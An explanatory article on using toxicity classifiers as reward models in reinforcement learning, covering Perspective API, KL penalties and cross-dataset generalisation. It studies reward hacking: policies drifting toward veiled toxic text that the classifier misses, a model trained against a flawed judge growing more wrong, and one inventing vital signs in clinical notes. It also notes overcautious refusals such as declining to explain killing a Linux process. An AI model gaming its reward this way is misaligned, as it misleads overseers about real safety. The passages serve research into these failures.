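# Whether toxicity classifiers used as reward models generalise to new toxic content and to the policy's own outputs

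## What does it mean to use a toxicity classifier as a reward model?

A toxicity classifier scores a text, usually from 0 to 1, for how likely people are to call it toxic. Publishers and online platforms adopted these classifiers in the late 2010s to help moderators handle abusive comments. Language models that learn from web text sometimes produce insults and slurs, and researchers later began using the classifiers to reduce this through reinforcement learning, which is one way to do so. The language model writes a continuation, the classifier scores it, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write continuations with low toxicity scores. The language model being trained is called the *policy*, and the classifier, whose score the policy is trained to improve, is called the *reward model*.

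Using an existing toxicity classifier as a reward model avoids the need to collect new labels. But its developers trained it on comments that people posted, and it now scores machine-written text that changes during training. High accuracy on comments doesn't guarantee accurate scores on this text. The same doubt applies to *guard models*, newer classifiers (usually language models themselves) that label chatbot prompts and responses as safe or unsafe.

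### From comments to a score

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) described in detail how to build a classifier for personal attacks, which are closely related to toxicity. They began with 63 million comments from the discussion pages of English Wikipedia. Fewer than 1% of a random sample were attacks, which left very few examples to learn from, so they added comments that users had made around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacking others. About 17% of those were attacks. The combined set contained 115,737 comments, each judged by at least ten crowd workers.

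The workers disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, came out at 0.45. Wulczyn and colleagues kept the disagreement as information. If seven of ten workers saw an attack, the training target for that comment was 0.7. Training then minimised the cross-entropy between the share of votes $q$ and the classifier's score $s$:

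$$L = -\,q\log s-(1-q)\log(1-s)$$

This loss is smallest when $s$ equals $q$, so the score is a prediction of the share of annotators who would object. The alternative is to set the target to 1 whenever a majority objects, which treats six votes the same as ten. Training on vote shares worked better in every model design the researchers tried, even for predicting the majority's verdict. Their best model scored a random attack higher than a random harmless comment about 97% of the time.

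The best-known classifier of this kind is Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit that grew out of the Wikipedia work. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives its last day as December 31, 2026. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make a participant leave the conversation. Raters choose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". Read literally, the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the raters' instructions require only one of the two, so the labels cover more than the published definition does.

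Researchers disagree about whether a Perspective score of 0.8 means that eight in ten readers would call the text toxic. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, treated the score as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section. A poorly calibrated score can still work as a reward if it ranks texts correctly, but the spacing between scores starts to matter when training weighs them against a penalty, as described below.

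In 2020 the model behind the service was a convolutional network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, replaced it with a Transformer that reads raw bytes, which helps with misspellings and emoji. They trained it on 38 million labelled records from the service's own traffic.

Those records are private, and most academic work relies on two corpora that Jigsaw released. Jigsaw lists about 160,000 comments in the first, which come from Wikipedia talk pages and were rated for toxicity by 5,000 crowd workers. It lists about 2 million in the second, from Civil Comments, a news-site commenting platform that closed in 2017. Both corpora were used in public machine-learning competitions, and "the Jigsaw data" can mean either. Most Civil Comments entries have up to ten raters, according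 to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), and the corpus records toxicity as the proportion of raters who judged the comment toxic. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that 8% of 1.8 million comments were toxic. Anyone can download classifiers trained on these corpora. The Detoxify family, which includes Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*, has one model for the Wikipedia competition and another for Civil Comments.

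### From a score to a reward

Rewards should be high when things go well, so the score needs turning around. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, did this in the simplest way. They sent the policy's whole output $y$ to Perspective and subtracted the toxicity score $T(y)$ from 1:

$$r(y) = 1 - T(y)$$

An output that scores 0.9 for toxicity receives a reward of 0.1. They also tried rewarding each sentence with the toxicity score of the text before it minus the score of the text including it. When these rewards are summed over a whole output, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the score of an empty text minus $T(y)$, so the total ranks outputs exactly as $1-T(y)$ does. The per-sentence rewards also show which sentence raised the toxicity score.

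Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a tutorial for an open-source training library, takes a different route. Its classifier has two labels, "neutral" and "toxic", and computes one raw number, a *logit*, for each. A softmax function turns the two logits into probabilities:

$$P(\text{neutral}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{neutral}}}}{e^{z_{\text{neutral}}}+e^{z_{\text{toxic}}}}$$

The developers tried the probability, the logarithm of the toxicity score, and the raw logit $z_{\text{neutral}}$ as rewards, and found that training converged most smoothly with the raw logit. They don't explain why, but saturation is a plausible reason. Once $P(\text{neutral})$ reaches 0.99, a better text can add at most 0.01 to a reward based on probability, while the logit can keep rising. The drawback is that the logit reward can keep growing long after any reader would have called the text harmless.

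### The KL penalty

Nothing in $1-T(y)$ depends on the prompt, or on whether the text makes sense. A policy that answered every prompt with the same polite phrase would collect nearly the full reward. The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the *reference model*, which is a frozen copy of the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. With the toxicity reward put in, the objective that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives reads:

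$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\,1-T(y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they part. The weight $\beta$ sets the price. In practice the algorithm estimates the penalty token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the policy gave the $t$-th token a probability of $p_t$ and the reference model gave it $p_t^{\text{ref}}$, the charge for that token is:

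$$\beta\,\log\frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{ref}}}$$

Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the policy has raised it to 0.4. The ratio is 2 and its logarithm is about 0.69, so with $\beta=0.1$ the penalty subtracts about 0.07 from the reward. Raising the probability is worthwhile only if it lowers the toxicity score by more than 0.07.

For a fixed reward the best possible policy has a closed form:

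$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

If the reference model assigns equal probability to two continuations, one with a toxicity score of 0.1 and the other with 0.9, the optimal policy is about 5 times as likely to produce the lower-scoring one at $\beta=0.5$ and about 3,000 times as likely at $\beta=0.1$. Small changes in $\beta$ therefore strongly affect how much the result depends on the classifier rather than the original language model.

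In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied, coherent and on topic; their reward for style did not measure coherence or relevance. It also keeps the policy within the range of text on which the reward model is valid, though this reason is weaker for a toxicity classifier than for the reward models they had in mind.

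### One training step

Wu and colleagues started from GPT-2 large, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. With their whole-output reward, one step works as follows (the scores are invented for illustration).

1. The algorithm draws a prompt, typically the first half of a sentence from the web.
2. The policy continues it for up to 48 tokens, sampling each from the smallest set of candidates that together hold 90% of the probability.
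3. Perspective scores the finished continuation. Say the score is 0.7. The reward is then 0.3, and the algorithm credits it to the last token.
4. The algorithm compares the policy's probability for each token with the reference model's and subtracts the KL charge.
5. A separate *value model* estimates how much reward the policy could have expected at that point. If the estimate was 0.6, this sample fell short by 0.3, and its *advantage* is roughly −0.3.
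6. The algorithm changes the policy's weights so that the tokens in this sample become less likely. A positive advantage would have made them more likely.

The update in the last step follows the policy gradient, where $A_t$ is the advantage at token $t$:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Wu and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which works on batches of samples and clips each update so that no step moves the policy very far. Some versions don't use the value model. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trained their own classifier on the Civil Comments data. They instead compared each sample's reward with the reward for the text the policy produces when it always picks the most likely token.

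The classifier stays fixed during training. The algorithm doesn't need access to the classifier's internals, because the gradient runs through the policy's probabilities and requires only a numerical reward. A web service with undisclosed weights can therefore serve as the reward model.

### "Off-policy" in two senses

Wu and colleagues call Perspective an "off-policy reward model" because its developers did not train it on outputs from the experiment's initial policy. (Outsiders can't quite rule out that some machine-written text reached Jigsaw through the service's traffic, but the data is overwhelmingly people's comments.) Here "off-policy" describes the texts used to train the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the term normally describes an algorithm that updates a policy using samples from some other policy. PPO is an on-policy algorithm, as *Generative Reward Models* (2024) notes,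 because it learns from what the current policy has just written. The detoxification experiment therefore combines an on-policy algorithm with an off-policy reward model.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes the same distinction and describes how reward models are usually trained. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They then sample pairs of responses from it, people pick the better response in each pair, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning starts from the same fine-tuned model, so at the first update the reward model scores the kind of text it was trained on. As the policy changes, the reward model fits the policy's outputs less well. Ackermann and colleagues show that if the reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly,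 collecting more labels on the starting model's responses won't generally fix this, because even unlimited data would fit the reward model to those responses rather than the current policy's.

Some teams collect new labels during training. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) drew most of its comparisons from the supervised starting models and some from policies already in reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues tested whether refreshing the labels helps. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with the refreshed reward model 71% of the time. On simple style tasks, such as continuing a story in a positive tone, refreshing made no clear difference. Toxicity looks more like the style tasks, which is mildly reassuring, but even the unrefreshed reward models in those tasks were trained on samples from the starting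 policy.

Unlike an ordinary reward model, a toxicity classifier faces a *distribution shift*, a difference between the texts it learned from and the texts it must score, before the first update. The KL penalty doesn't remove this shift. It keeps the policy's outputs close to those of the reference model, here GPT-2, which resemble an ordinary reward model's training data but not the comments the classifier was trained on.

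A small check by Gehman and colleagues gives a rough idea of the gap between web text and model outputs before training starts. Three of them judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs and compared their verdicts with Perspective's. Agreement was 88% on the web documents and 80% on GPT-2's text, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. With samples this small, the drop in agreement could be due to chance. The drop in correlation is harder to explain that way, though it may partly reflect the kind of text rather than whether a model wrote it.

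Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier as a reward model for a task similar to reducing toxicity. They trained it to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews and used its log odds as the reward for continuing book excerpts in a positive tone. Labellers preferred a second policy, whose reward model was trained on 5,000 human comparisons of the policy's own continuations, by 77% to 23%. That advantage may not come only from training on the policy's own text, because a happy passage in a novel differs from a favourable product review whoever writes them.

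### RealToxicityPrompts

Most experiments of this kind take their prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. Gehman and colleagues built it by scoring sentences from a large corpus of English web pages with Perspective and taking 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in all. They then split each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. About 22,000 prompts are themselves toxic, with a score of at least 0.5. The rest can still lead to toxic continuations, especially if they end with an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of".

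To test a model, Gehman and colleagues sample 25 continuations per prompt, score them all, and report two numbers. *Expected maximum toxicity* takes the worst score for each prompt and averages it over the prompts. In the notation of *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), lightly adapted, with $\mathcal{P}$ the set of prompts, $K$ the number of samples and $y_i$ the $i$-th continuation of prompt $p$:

$$\mathrm{EMT}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\;\max_{1\le i\le K}\,T(y_i)$$

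*Probability of toxicity* is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. For two prompts whose worst continuations score 0.8 and 0.3, expected maximum toxicity is 0.55 and probability of toxicity is 0.5. The small version of GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a probability of toxicity of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts, compared with 0.75 and 0.88 on toxic ones.

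Both numbers depend on $K$, because drawing more continuations makes a toxic one more likely. Wu and colleagues, who report a large fall in toxicity, take the maximum over 4 samples, while *PolygloToxicityPrompts* uses 10, so figures from different papers often can't be compared. More importantly, no person reads the continuations. Both metrics summarise $T$, the same function that a policy trained on Perspective optimises.

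Whether the classifier generalises is therefore two questions. The first is whether it recognises new toxic content that people write, such as a slur coined after its training data was collected, a forum's code words, or an insult that contains no rude words. This text doesn't depend on the classifier, so researchers can collect it, label it and count the errors. The second is whether it scores the policy's outputs correctly as training changes them. The classifier's scores influence what the policy writes next, so a test set gathered before training may look nothing like the outputs at the end. A classifier that catches this year's slurs could still fail on fluent, polite-sounding text from a policy trained for thousands of updates to get low toxicity scores.

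## Why can a classifier that is accurate on comments mislead a model trained against it?

A classifier's test accuracy weights each kind of error by how often it occurs in comments, but training a policy against the classifier changes those frequencies. If the classifier scores a toxic sentence as harmless (a *miss*), the sentence earns a high reward and the policy becomes more likely to write others like it. An error too rare to affect a test result can therefore end up in a large part of the policy's output. Researchers call it *reward exploitation* when the reward rises because of the classifier's errors rather than a fall in toxicity.

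### The same errors, averaged over different text

Let $\tau(y)$ be the true toxicity of a text, 1 if readers would call it toxic and 0 if they wouldn't, and let $T(y)$ be the classifier's score as before. The average true toxicity of a policy $\pi$ then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\tau(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[T(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\tau(y)-T(y)]$$

Training lowers the first term on the right, the mean classifier score, which developers can monitor. The other term is the classifier's average error on the policy's own outputs, and measuring it requires people to rate those outputs. A test on comments measures only the classifier's error on comments, and the training objective does not keep that error close to the error on the policy's outputs.

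Even the best of Wulczyn and colleagues' classifiers failed to score an attack above a harmless comment in about 3% of pairs. That is a small error rate on a test, but in nearly all of those pairs a policy trained against the classifier would get more reward for the attack than for the harmless comment.

### Where the KL-penalised objective leads

The previous section gave the best policy under a KL penalty without proving it. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, include a short derivation. For a fixed prompt $x$, define

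$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

where $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z$. Put this into the objective, and the reference model drops out:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

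$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the objective is highest when the last KL term reaches its minimum of zero, at $\pi=\pi^*$.

To see what errors do, split the reward $1-T(y)$ into the reward a perfect classifier would give, $r^*(y)=1-\tau(y)$, and the error $e(y)=\tau(y)-T(y)$. The odds of one output against another become

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r^*(y)-r^*(y')}{\beta}\Big)\exp\!\Big(\frac{e(y)-e(y')}{\beta}\Big)$$

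If the classifier scores $y'$ correctly, an error $e$ on $y$ multiplies the odds of $y$ over $y'$ by $\exp(e/\beta)$. At $\beta=0.1$, an error of 0.1 multiplies them by 2.7 and an error of 0.5 by about 150. An error common to all texts cancels, so a classifier that scores everything 0.05 too high leaves the odds unchanged.

A lemma in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) limits how much a classifier's errors can change the resulting policy if they are small on every output. If no error exceeds $\varepsilon$, the probability of any set of outputs differs by at most $\tfrac12(\exp(2\varepsilon/\beta)-1)$ between that policy and the one a perfect reward would produce. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 11 percentage points. Toxicity classifiers don't meet the condition, because the error on a single miss can be close to 1 even if misses are rare.

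### A worked example

Suppose the reference model writes three kinds of text (the numbers are invented). Benign text makes up 90% of its output, and the classifier scores it 0.05. Openly toxic text, with slurs and swearing, makes up 9% and scores 0.95. Veiled toxic text, such as a politely worded suggestion that some group is less than human, makes up 1% and scores 0.01, because it has none of the words the classifier reacts to. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier labels 99% of the outputs correctly.

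At $\beta=0.1$ and with a reward of $1-T(y)$, the formula multiplies the three shares by $\exp(9.5)$, $\exp(0.5)$ and $\exp(9.9)$. Only the ratios matter, so divide everything by $\exp(9.5)$. That leaves weights of 0.9 for benign text, 0.00001 for openly toxic text and 0.0149 for veiled toxic text. They add up to 0.9149, and the veiled share is 0.0149/0.9149, or 1.6%. Other values of $\beta$ work the same way:

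| | Benign | Openly toxic | Veiled toxic | True toxicity | Mean classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% | 0.1306 |
| β = 0.2 | 98.6% | 0.11% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.0505 |
| β = 0.1 | 98.4% | under 0.01% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.0494 |
| β = 0.02 | 92.4% | under 0.01% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 0.0470 |
| β = 0.01 | 62.2% | under 0.01% | 37.8% | 37.8% | 0.0349 |

Training at $\beta=0.2$ cuts true toxicity by a factor of seven, to about 1.4%, and the minimum, near $\beta=0.18$, is about the same. Below that, true toxicity rises while the mean classifier score keeps falling, so a developer who chose by the score would pick a policy whose output is more than a third toxic. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this pattern over-optimisation, in which optimising a proxy objective first improves the real one and then harms it. Researchers usually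 trace the curve with a stronger "gold" reward model instead of people. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward outputs that the reference model can produce. In this example, those outputs are all toxic.

Checking the classifier on the reference model's outputs might not reveal the problem. A random sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no veiled toxic text. The problem can also exist when the reward correlates positively with true acceptability across the model's usual output. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of this with three possible outputs, where the least acceptable one has a probability of 2% and gets the highest reward.

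Dandapanthula and colleagues found much the same thing with a real language model and a real judge. Their model answered trivia questions after a user had voiced a wrong belief, and a second model, prompted to reward agreement with the user, judged the answers. They allowed only two answers per question, the correct one and the user's, so they could compute the optimal policy exactly from the formula. The starting model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and the optimal policy at $\beta=0.25$ (in the notation used here) was wrong 37.7% of the time. Replacing the judge's scores with the truth on 256 answers sampled from the starting model still left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of the samples were correct answers, on which the judge needed little correction. Because this judge was deliberately flawed, the size of the effect is weak evidence about toxicity classifiers.

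### Ways to lower β without meaning to

Training can have the same effect as setting $\beta$ to 0.01 even if the developer never sets it that low, because some methods periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows for image generators that the tilts from successive rounds multiply if every round reaches its optimum and the reward stays fixed. The same algebra applies to text. Ten rounds at $\beta=0.1$ are then equivalent to one round at $\beta=0.01$, and the true toxicity in the example rises from 1.6% to 38%.

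The form of the reward also affects how much veiled toxic text the model produces. Suppose the developer uses the log odds that a text is harmless, $\log\frac{1-T(y)}{T(y)}$, instead of $1-T(y)$, and picks $\beta$ so that openly toxic text shrinks relative to benign text by the same factor as at $\beta=0.1$ in the table. Veiled toxic text then makes up 12% of the output instead of 1.6%, because log odds magnify the difference between scores of 0.05 and 0.01, which is tiny under $1-T(y)$. The raw logits that Hugging Face's developers preferred for their smooth training may have a similar effect.

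*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a more extreme danger with unbounded rewards. If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the reference model and being no better than it. A bounded reward rules out such policies, but a KL penalty alone doesn't. The bounded reward $1-T(y)$ can multiply the odds of one output against another by at most $\exp(1/\beta)$. The two ordinary reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared light-tailed, so this failure may be uncommon even without a bound. Every figure in the table comes from a bounded reward, but at $\beta=0.01$ the limit on the odds multiplier is $\exp(100)$, which is too large to help.

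### Removal, concentration and growth

The example contains three changes that can happen together.

*Removal* is the decrease in the kind of toxic text that the classifier catches. At $\beta=0.1$, openly toxic text falls from 9% of the output to almost nothing. Removal is the purpose of the training and accounts for nearly all the benefit.

*Concentration* is a rise in the share of the remaining toxic text that the classifier misses. In the example, veiled text makes up 10% of all toxic text from the reference model and 99.9% at $\beta=0.1$. Removal leads to concentration almost automatically, even when total toxicity falls sharply. If veiled toxic text scored 0.2 instead of 0.01, the classifier would still miss it at a cut-off of 0.5, but benign text would have the better reward. At $\beta=0.1$, veiled text would then fall from 1% to 0.25% of the output and total toxicity from 10% to 0.25%,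 yet the classifier would miss over 99% of the remaining toxic text.

*Growth* is a rise in missed toxic text as a share of everything the policy writes. In the original example, this share rises from 1% to 1.6% at $\beta=0.1$. Part of the rise occurs because training moves probability away from openly toxic text. Spreading that probability proportionally over veiled toxic text and benign text would raise the veiled share to 1.1%. The rest occurs because the classifier gives veiled toxic text a higher reward than benign text, and only this part keeps increasing as $\beta$ falls.

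Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, where they train chatbots against safety judges. They call it *concentration* when the judge confidently passes a rising share of the harmful responses but the amount of harm passed this way falls, and *escape* when that amount rises significantly. A trained model may therefore be far safer than before even if most of its remaining toxic outputs get past its classifier.

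In the example, whether missed toxic text spreads depends on how it scores relative to ordinary harmless text. A veiled insult spreads if it scores 0.01 but shrinks if it scores 0.2, while training removes a slur whether it scores 0.75 or 0.95. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this point more generally. It assumes that true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the reward model only shuffles them among outputs. Training then scales the probability of an output with reward $u$ in proportion to $\exp(u/\beta)$. At $\beta=0.1$, 63% of the trained policy's probability falls on what had been the top-scoring tenth of outputs. The paper compares reward models that reverse the order of the best outputs with ones that reverse the order of the worst. Errors among the best outputs made performance collapse as the policy moved away from the reference model, and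 a reward model that ranked only the top 10% correctly still did nearly as well as a perfect one. Real toxicity scores often bunch near zero, which weakens the effect at moderate $\beta$, as the table shows. Still, the classifier's accuracy matters most among texts it considers harmless, and tests built around clear abuse barely measure that.

### Harmless text that disappears

False alarms have the opposite effect and make harmless text rarer. Suppose that 5 points of the benign 90% are harmless sentences about violence or illness that the classifier scores 0.6. Their share of the output falls from 5% to 0.4% at $\beta=0.2$ and to 0.02% at $\beta=0.1$, so the policy in effect stops writing about those subjects.

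The classifier can mislead the policy even when its scores stay below the cut-off, because the policy trains on the score itself. If the classifier had scored the same sentences 0.3, a test would have counted every one of them as correct, but they would still have fallen to about 0.5% of the output at $\beta=0.1$.

False alarms are also harder to notice than misses. Readers can complain about a toxic output, but they can't see that a harmless sentence is missing, and every toxicity metric improves when the policy stops producing it. Later training doesn't correct the error, because the policy rarely samples that text again. Lambert gives the example of early chatbots that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, but adds that system prompts and separate safety filters contributed to those refusals along with training.

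### Why low test error guarantees so little

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound that shows what a guarantee would need. Let $h$ be the true reward, $r$ the learned one and $\rho$ the distribution of the labelled texts, which for a toxicity classifier means comments. Let $J$ be the KL-penalised objective computed with $h$. Then

$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi_r)\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\;C\;\mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(h-r)$$

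The left side is the *regret*, the loss from training on $r$ instead of $h$. The variance is a kind of test error. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio of an output's probability under a trained policy to its probability under $\rho$, taken over all outputs and over policies trained on $r$ or on blends of $r$ and $h$. If comments almost never contain the kind of text the policy learns to write, $C$ is very large and a small test error doesn't guarantee a small regret. Ackermann and colleagues reweight a reward model's training data towards the current policy's text, but that also requires data containing such text.

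In a broad class of cases, no better proof could establish the failed guarantee, according to a 2025 ICML paper that Lukas wrote with five co-authors and summarises in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. The paper sets a tolerated average error $\varepsilon$ for the reward model on its training distribution and a maximum regret $L$ for the policy, on a scale that compares its true reward with the best achievable. A training distribution is *safe* if every reward model within the error tolerance leads to a policy with regret below $L$.

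Without a penalty, a distribution is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least $L$ and writes only text that is rare enough in the training data. The proof constructs a reward model that gives this rare text the highest reward and is correct everywhere else. If the text makes up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data, the average error can stay within the tolerance even though the bad policy is optimal under this reward model. Lukas gives the example of a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. A comment classifier could give such text any score without changing its test accuracy.

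The result also holds with a penalty, but under stricter conditions, because the reward for the rare text must be large enough to outweigh the penalty for moving towards it. Lukas and co-authors also prove a version for KL-penalised training with a reward model trained on comparisons of the reference model's own outputs. It applies if every prompt has at least one response that is bad and sufficiently improbable under the reference model. They expect language models to meet this condition, because a language model puts almost all its probability on a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

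The paper also shows that if the training distribution gives every output some probability, a small enough $\varepsilon$ makes that distribution safe. But the required $\varepsilon$ shrinks with the probability of the rarest output. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are around $10^{94}$ possible continuations of 20 tokens. The rarest can't have a probability above $10^{-94}$, and no test could establish an error that small.

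These are worst-case results, in which a single badly behaved reward model makes a distribution unsafe even if ordinary training would never produce that model. Lukas acknowledges this and expects deep learning to do better than the worst case. The penalised versions also fit toxicity classifiers imperfectly, because their proofs rely on very large rewards and $1-T(y)$ cannot exceed 1. If benign text already scores 0.95, an unfamiliar toxic style can score at most 0.05 higher. With that advantage, a style with a starting probability of one in a million would make up more than half the output only if $\beta$ fell below about 0.004.

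### What a finite training run reaches

The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, but an actual run learns only from texts that the policy samples. Lee and colleagues drew 76,800 responses in each run. A style with a probability of 1% would appear about 770 times, and a one-in-a-million style would most likely never appear unless training on similar text made it more probable.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that reward errors on outputs that are improbable at the start hardly affect training over a limited time, even with exact gradients, which take every possible output into account instead of only a sample. This is because each output's direct effect on the policy is proportional to its probability times its *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. The proof covers simplified policies with a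 single prompt, and for longer runs it applies only to rarer outputs.

In the worked example the average reward starts at 0.87, which gives benign text an advantage of 0.08 and veiled toxic text an advantage of 0.12. Multiplying each advantage by the text's probability gives an initial update of 0.073 towards benign text and 0.0012 towards veiled toxic text. If the policy treats each kind as a single output, benign text grows so much faster that veiled text at first loses share, even though the optimum at any $\beta$ in the table has more veiled text than the reference model. Its share would grow only much later, if the run lasted that long. This result depends on how the policy groups texts, because a network that generalises from one veiled insult to others could start producing more of them sooner.

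Lee and colleagues' runs are consistent with this. Their main setting used a reward of 1 minus the judged probability of harm and $\beta=0.001$, at which a difference of 0.01 in reward would multiply the odds by about 22,000. Taken literally, the formula implies a policy that produces almost only the highest-scoring outputs. Yet over the 300 steps of training, the amount of harm that the judge confidently passed, as measured by a separate guard model, fell in all 11 runs with this kind of reward.

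Outputs that the judge overrates do become more common in real training runs when they are common enough at the start. Dandapanthula and colleagues trained a model to write clinical notes against a judge that scored completeness. They had first corrected the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes that the model wrote before training, but the judge still overrated notes with invented vital signs. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% after 128 updates.

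A classifier's accuracy therefore does little to predict the result of training against it unless one also knows which policy it will train and for how long. Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models against 13 reward models, then compared the reward models' ranking accuracy with the improvement in scores from a separate reward model that stood in for the truth. Even for accuracy measures adjusted to ignore harmless errors, the correlation stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

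## How well do toxicity classifiers recognise toxic content unlike their training data?

Toxicity classifiers recognise profane, open abuse almost wherever it appears. They do much worse on hostility without swear words, on unfamiliar kinds of text such as requests to a chatbot, and on languages or definitions of harm that their training data didn't cover. Researchers measured these weaknesses on human-written text or purpose-built test cases, not on outputs from a policy that had adapted to the classifier, so the results describe errors that exist before reinforcement learning begins.

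### Training on one corpus and testing on another

Researchers usually train a classifier on one labelled corpus and test it on another. Most studies report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the toxic and non-toxic classes.

Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, reviewed the early cross-dataset experiments. Gröndahl and co-authors trained two neural networks on one Twitter hate speech corpus and tested them on another, and macro-F1 fell by more than 30 points. Swamy and co-authors did the same with BERT, a pretrained Transformer, and saw drops of 2 to 30 points. According to *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), the most common drop across such studies is 20 to 40 points.

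Some of the original scores were too high. Arango and co-authors examined two models previously considered state of the art and found a mistake in each. One model's features were computed from the training and test data together. For the other, examples were duplicated before the data was split, so copies of the same text could end up in both the training and test sets. Both models lost about 30 points on a new corpus.

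The choice of training corpus matters too, though researchers disagree about which properties help. In a study by Wiegand and co-authors, classifiers trained on any of three corpora, including Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, scored above 70 on the other two, while pairings with other corpora gave scores of around 60 or less. Wiegand and co-authors credited the three corpora's higher share of explicit abuse and less biased sampling. Swamy and co-authors instead credited a large share of abusive posts, but the two corpora that transferred best in Wiegand's study had the smallest share of such posts.

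F1 depends on a cut-off between toxic and non-toxic, and a reward doesn't use one. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) report AUC, which doesn't need a cut-off. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. They fine-tuned older BERT-type models and newer large language models on one hate speech corpus at a time, then tested each model on that corpus and four others.

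| Classifier | Trained on Measuring Hate Speech: same corpus | Other four | Trained on HateXplain: same corpus | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.866 | 0.688 |
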